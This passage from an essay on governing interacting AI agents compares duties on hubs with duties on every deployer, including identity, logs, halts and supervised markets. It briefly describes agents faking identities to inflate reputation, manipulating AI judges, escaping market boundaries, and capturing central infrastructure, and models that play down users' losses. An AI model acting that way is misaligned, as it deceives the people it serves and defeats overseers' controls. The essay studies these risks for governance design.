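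Davidson also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond, with help from capable AI, and that handing decisions to reliable AI could improve on human judgement. But seeing a problem is not enough if each company loses business by acting on it. Davidson considers a version with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. In this version, customers come to prefer systems that play down what people are losing, and Davidson finds it more convincing than expected.

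Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. But an interruption might only slow the process, because companies could replace many more people with the models they already have.

A hub duty could still help in two ways without requiring providers to refuse anyone. Providers could regularly publish estimates of how often a person still checks what agents do, as Anthropic once did for its customers' tool calls. Governments could also tax AI use more easily through a few providers than through every deployer. Legislatures would still have to decide who should receive the money and which jobs should stay with people.

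### The duties proposed for everyone

Much of what Reid and colleagues suggest would apply to every organisation that uses agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) go further and propose closely supervised markets for agents. They work at Google DeepMind, so their employer would be among the companies most affected. They mainly worry that many limited agents could together reach general intelligence before any single system does, but most of their measures would also apply to ordinary harms.

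| Proposal | Who would bear it | What it could detect or limit | Burden on a small deployer | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity tied to an owner | Deployers and an issuer | One owner behind many agents | Small if free and automatic | Yes, for some payments |
| Logging | Deployers and a shared log | The order of events across companies | Storage and privacy | Yes, inside companies |
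| Incident reporting | Whoever finds a failure | Faults that recur elsewhere | Staff time and reputation | Yes, mostly for public incidents |
| Exposure limits | Deployers | Large losses | Some lost business | Yes, by single companies |
| Automatic halts | Deployers and platforms | Fast chain reactions | Lost sales during false alarms | Yes, on stock exchanges |
| Population-level monitoring | Deployers and an analyst | Patterns across many owners | Supplying data | Only in related fields |
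| Supervised agent markets | Operators and owners | Most of the above | Tests, deposits and fees | Not as a whole |

Neither group estimates these costs in money, so judgements of the burden are rough. The main concern is costs that don't depend on a company's size. If compliance cost every deployer $20,000 a year, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while one with $200,000 would spend 10%. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to depend on size.

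But exempting small deployers can defeat a rule meant to change what most agents do. After the storm, exempting the deployers of a third of the agents would leave some travellers stranded, just as leaving out the open-weight agents did.

### Identity comes first

Most of the other duties depend on knowing who owns an agent. A $600 fine for collusion, for example, achieves little if the owner can abandon the fined agent and register a new one for $5.

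Fake identities can also create false trust. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers many identities and has them all recommend one another. Another agent checks the first agent's reputation, sees what look like many satisfied partners, and makes a deal. If each identity were linked to a verified owner, the reputation system could discard recommendations between identities with the same owner.

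Technical standards for such credentials already exist, but there is not yet an issuer that almost everyone accepts. Reid and colleagues compare such an issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. Issuing credentials for agents is harder than this comparison suggests. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a web address. Tying an agent to a legal person means checking documents or company records, which is slower, costs more and creates a store of personal data.

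Cancelling an identity is also difficult. Without a central service in contact with everyone who might check a credential, they may not learn that it is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but that suits an agent that runs for an hour better than one that runs for months.

Even a perfect identity system would reveal little about interaction harms by itself. For example, if ten thousand honest travellers each used a verified agent, every agent could still hold three seats.

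### Logs and incident reports

Investigators need logs that can be combined to reconstruct what happened between companies. In Reid and colleagues' design, each company signs the record of what its own agents did, and a shared system joins the records so that later changes can be detected. The signature commits a company to its record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

Joined logs would have shown why the florist's roses wilted, but would have prevented it only if a person or program had checked the logs in time. Full logs also contain customers' messages and business secrets, which a small company may struggle to protect.

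Incident reports could warn other companies about a fault before they discover it. Existing collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, record harms only once they are public. Reid and colleagues think the most useful cases are the subtle failures that companies find and fix in private. Tomašev and colleagues would let only approved people and monitoring systems see reports of weaknesses, because attackers could use a public list.

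A legal duty to report would produce more reports, but only of events that someone recognised as failures. The travellers' agents did what their owners wanted, so the owners would have had nothing to report. The stranded travellers might have complained, though each knew only that there were no seats.

### Limits and automatic halts

A company can limit its own agents' spending and actions without waiting for anyone else, and it has a reason to, since the limits protect its own money. Walmart already uses agents that negotiate with suppliers within set bounds. Such limits do less to protect other people, since a traveller's agent could place three free holds without exceeding any budget.

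When agents share a scarce resource, a limit has to bind all of them, because a deployer that voluntarily restrains its agents leaves more for the others to take. In an experiment called GovSim, language models managed a shared stock such as fish or pasture. With neutral instructions, they used it up quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for the burden they place on others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text were already there, because repetition makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate.

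A booking system could charge for spare holds in the same way. Suppose a night without transport costs a traveller $200. When every agent holds three seats, it takes three released seats to get one more traveller home, so each spare hold costs other people about $67. If most agents hold only one, seats are left over and a spare hold costs nobody anything. The right fee depends on how many seats other agents are holding, so the operator would need to adjust it quickly. Unlike a cap on holds, a fee also favours travellers who can pay.

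Automatic halts are meant for harms that grow faster than people can respond. Stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too quickly, partly because of events such as the 2010 "flash crash", which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US shares. Reid and colleagues imagine something similar among shopping agents. One energy supplier cuts its price, many agents switch to it, the supplier raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next supplier. A compulsory delay before each switch would slow the cycle.

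A halt would not have helped the stranded travellers, because it would have frozen the holds in place and kept the 5,000 people without seats from finding any.

Halting agents on several platforms at once is harder still. Nobody has the authority to order it, and it is unclear whether an operator that halted them would have to compensate others for lost business. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may have passed parts of its task to other agents, so whoever stops it must be able to find and stop those too.

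Both groups would hide the exact conditions that trigger a halt, so that agents can't stay just short of triggering one. But honest deployers then couldn't know whether an ordinary burst of orders would get their agents suspended. A large company can survive a day's suspension more easily than a small one, so a fast appeal would matter most to small deployers.

### Monitoring and supervised markets

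Population-level monitoring means looking for patterns across many owners' agents, such as prices that rise together. A marketplace operator can do this because the agents trade through it. In an open environment, the data would have to come from volunteers, and sellers who profit from high prices have no reason to provide it.

The closest example is a 2025 trial in finance organised by Swift, which carries messages between banks. Thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. This is encouraging for privacy, but the banks knew one another, wanted the same result and had Swift to organise them. Agents in an open environment have none of these advantages.

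Tomašev and colleagues would avoid the problem by moving agents into supervised markets. A typical job might go as follows.

1. An owner registers an agent under a verified legal identity and shows that it has passed safety tests.
2. For a high-stakes task, the agent puts down a deposit, which it loses if it acts maliciously or carelessly.
3. A program holds the payment and the limits of the task, such as data that the agent may not use.
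4. Another AI system judges the result, and the program pays only if the work passes.
5. Overseers watch the whole market and can slow it down or stop it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Agents could manipulate the AI judge. The market has to be separate from the outside world to be safe, but it is valuable only if it affects that world, and every connection between the two is a possible escape route. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so buyers who can't tell safe agents from unsafe ones may choose the cheaper kind. Certificates that buyers trust could help safe agents charge more.

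Owners can also stay outside a supervised market. If trading on the open internet is cheaper, the supervised market will attract mainly careful owners. To bring in the others, it would need either a law requiring its use or control of something people need, such as train seats. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

### The moral case for sharing responsibility

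Some philosophers argue that participants should share responsibility for a harm even when none of them did anything wrong.

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), Luciano Floridi considered harms that result from many actions, each of them morally neutral. He proposed treating everyone whose action contributed as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. He modelled this on strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was not careless. After the storm, those responsible would include the travellers, the model providers and the booking system. Expecting to answer for the result would give them all a reason to prevent it.

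One example in Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who becomes homeless although the landlords and officials she deals with all follow the rules and some are kind to her. Young argued that people who take part in the processes behind such an outcome share a responsibility to change them together. She was less interested in who should answer for the past. How much each person should do depends partly on their power over the processes, how much they benefit and their ability to organise others.

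Neither view implies that everyone should have the same legal duty. The booking system should do far more than any traveller on Young's view, because it can end the shortage by changing one rule. Shared moral responsibility is therefore compatible with duties on hubs, and may support them.

The usual objection to a duty shared by everyone is that nobody will perform it. Floridi tries to avoid this by giving each contributor full responsibility instead of a small share, but one contributor among ten thousand can still expect someone else to be asked first. Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that if people never deserve blame for having failed to act, they can go on failing indefinitely.

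A duty on everyone is harder to enforce than a duty on a few hubs. Suppose a regulator can inspect 1,000 companies a year and a duty covers 100,000 deployers. Each deployer has a 1% chance of being inspected, so a breach that earns $300 remains profitable unless the penalty is at least $30,000. A penalty that large could ruin a small business over a minor breach. If the duty covers only ten hubs, the regulator can inspect all of them, and the penalty need only match what the breach earned. This is a strong practical reason to start with the hubs, but only where they can affect the harm.

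### Registries and monitors as new hubs

Several of the duties proposed for everyone would require new central bodies to issue the identities, keep the shared log, analyse the data and decide when to halt. Each body would be a hub, because a rule placed on it would affect many agents at once. The ecosystem-wide approach would therefore also rely on hubs, though different ones from the companies that train the models.

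These bodies could be dangerous because whoever controls the identity registry can shut a rival or critic out of the market by cancelling a credential. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a capable enough group of agents, could capture the central infrastructure and disable it or turn it into a weapon.

Systems built on decentralised technology can still have central components. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes governing agents through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together, but its design includes a "Rules Hub", a "Task Hub" and a "Logging Hub". It is a working paper from the foundation behind the blockchain, which has its own digital token, so it is better evidence of what designers propose than of what works.

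A safer arrangement would give each body as little information and power as possible. An identity registry could confirm that two agents have the same owner without naming the owner or reading any messages. One organisation could keep the log and another could have the power to halt agents, so that anyone who captured one organisation would not control both functions. This split could slow the response to a fast chain reaction, because the body that sees the problem has to persuade the body that can stop it.

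### Whether Ostrom's approach avoids a centre

Reid and colleagues hope that open environments can be governed polycentrically, by several independent authorities operating in the same area. The idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without a central government or private owners in charge.

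One was the Swiss village of Törbel. Under a rule from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A family's capacity to feed cows through the winter was hard to fake, and neighbours could check that the rule was followed by counting cows. Ostrom found that lasting systems tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. The enforcer in the laboratory market used the same kind of penalties.

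Owners of agents could adopt such rules as a group. Florists, wholesalers and hauliers, for example, could agree that no agent may change a collection time without telling the cold store. These businesses know their trade better than a model provider does, and a firm that kept breaking the rule would lose partners it needs.

The open internet lacks much of what made Törbel's arrangement work. The villagers knew one another and could not return under a new name, whereas an agent's owner may be anonymous, live in another country and never deal with the same partner twice. Ostrom's findings therefore apply better to repeated dealings within an industry than to chance meetings between strangers' agents.

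Polycentric governance can have hubs too. Ostrom's research on American police found that small departments often served residents at least as well as large ones, but relied on larger bodies for specialised work such as crime laboratories. Let's Encrypt started as one of many certificate issuers and became nearly universal because it was free and easy to use. A successful registry of agents could become central in the same way, without any law requiring it.

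If several registries do survive, owners can choose among them, which limits the power of each but also lets careless owners pick the one with the weakest rules. Partial compliance would still ease a shortage, but a false belief or a malicious instruction could keep spreading even if only a few very busy agents joined the weakest registry.
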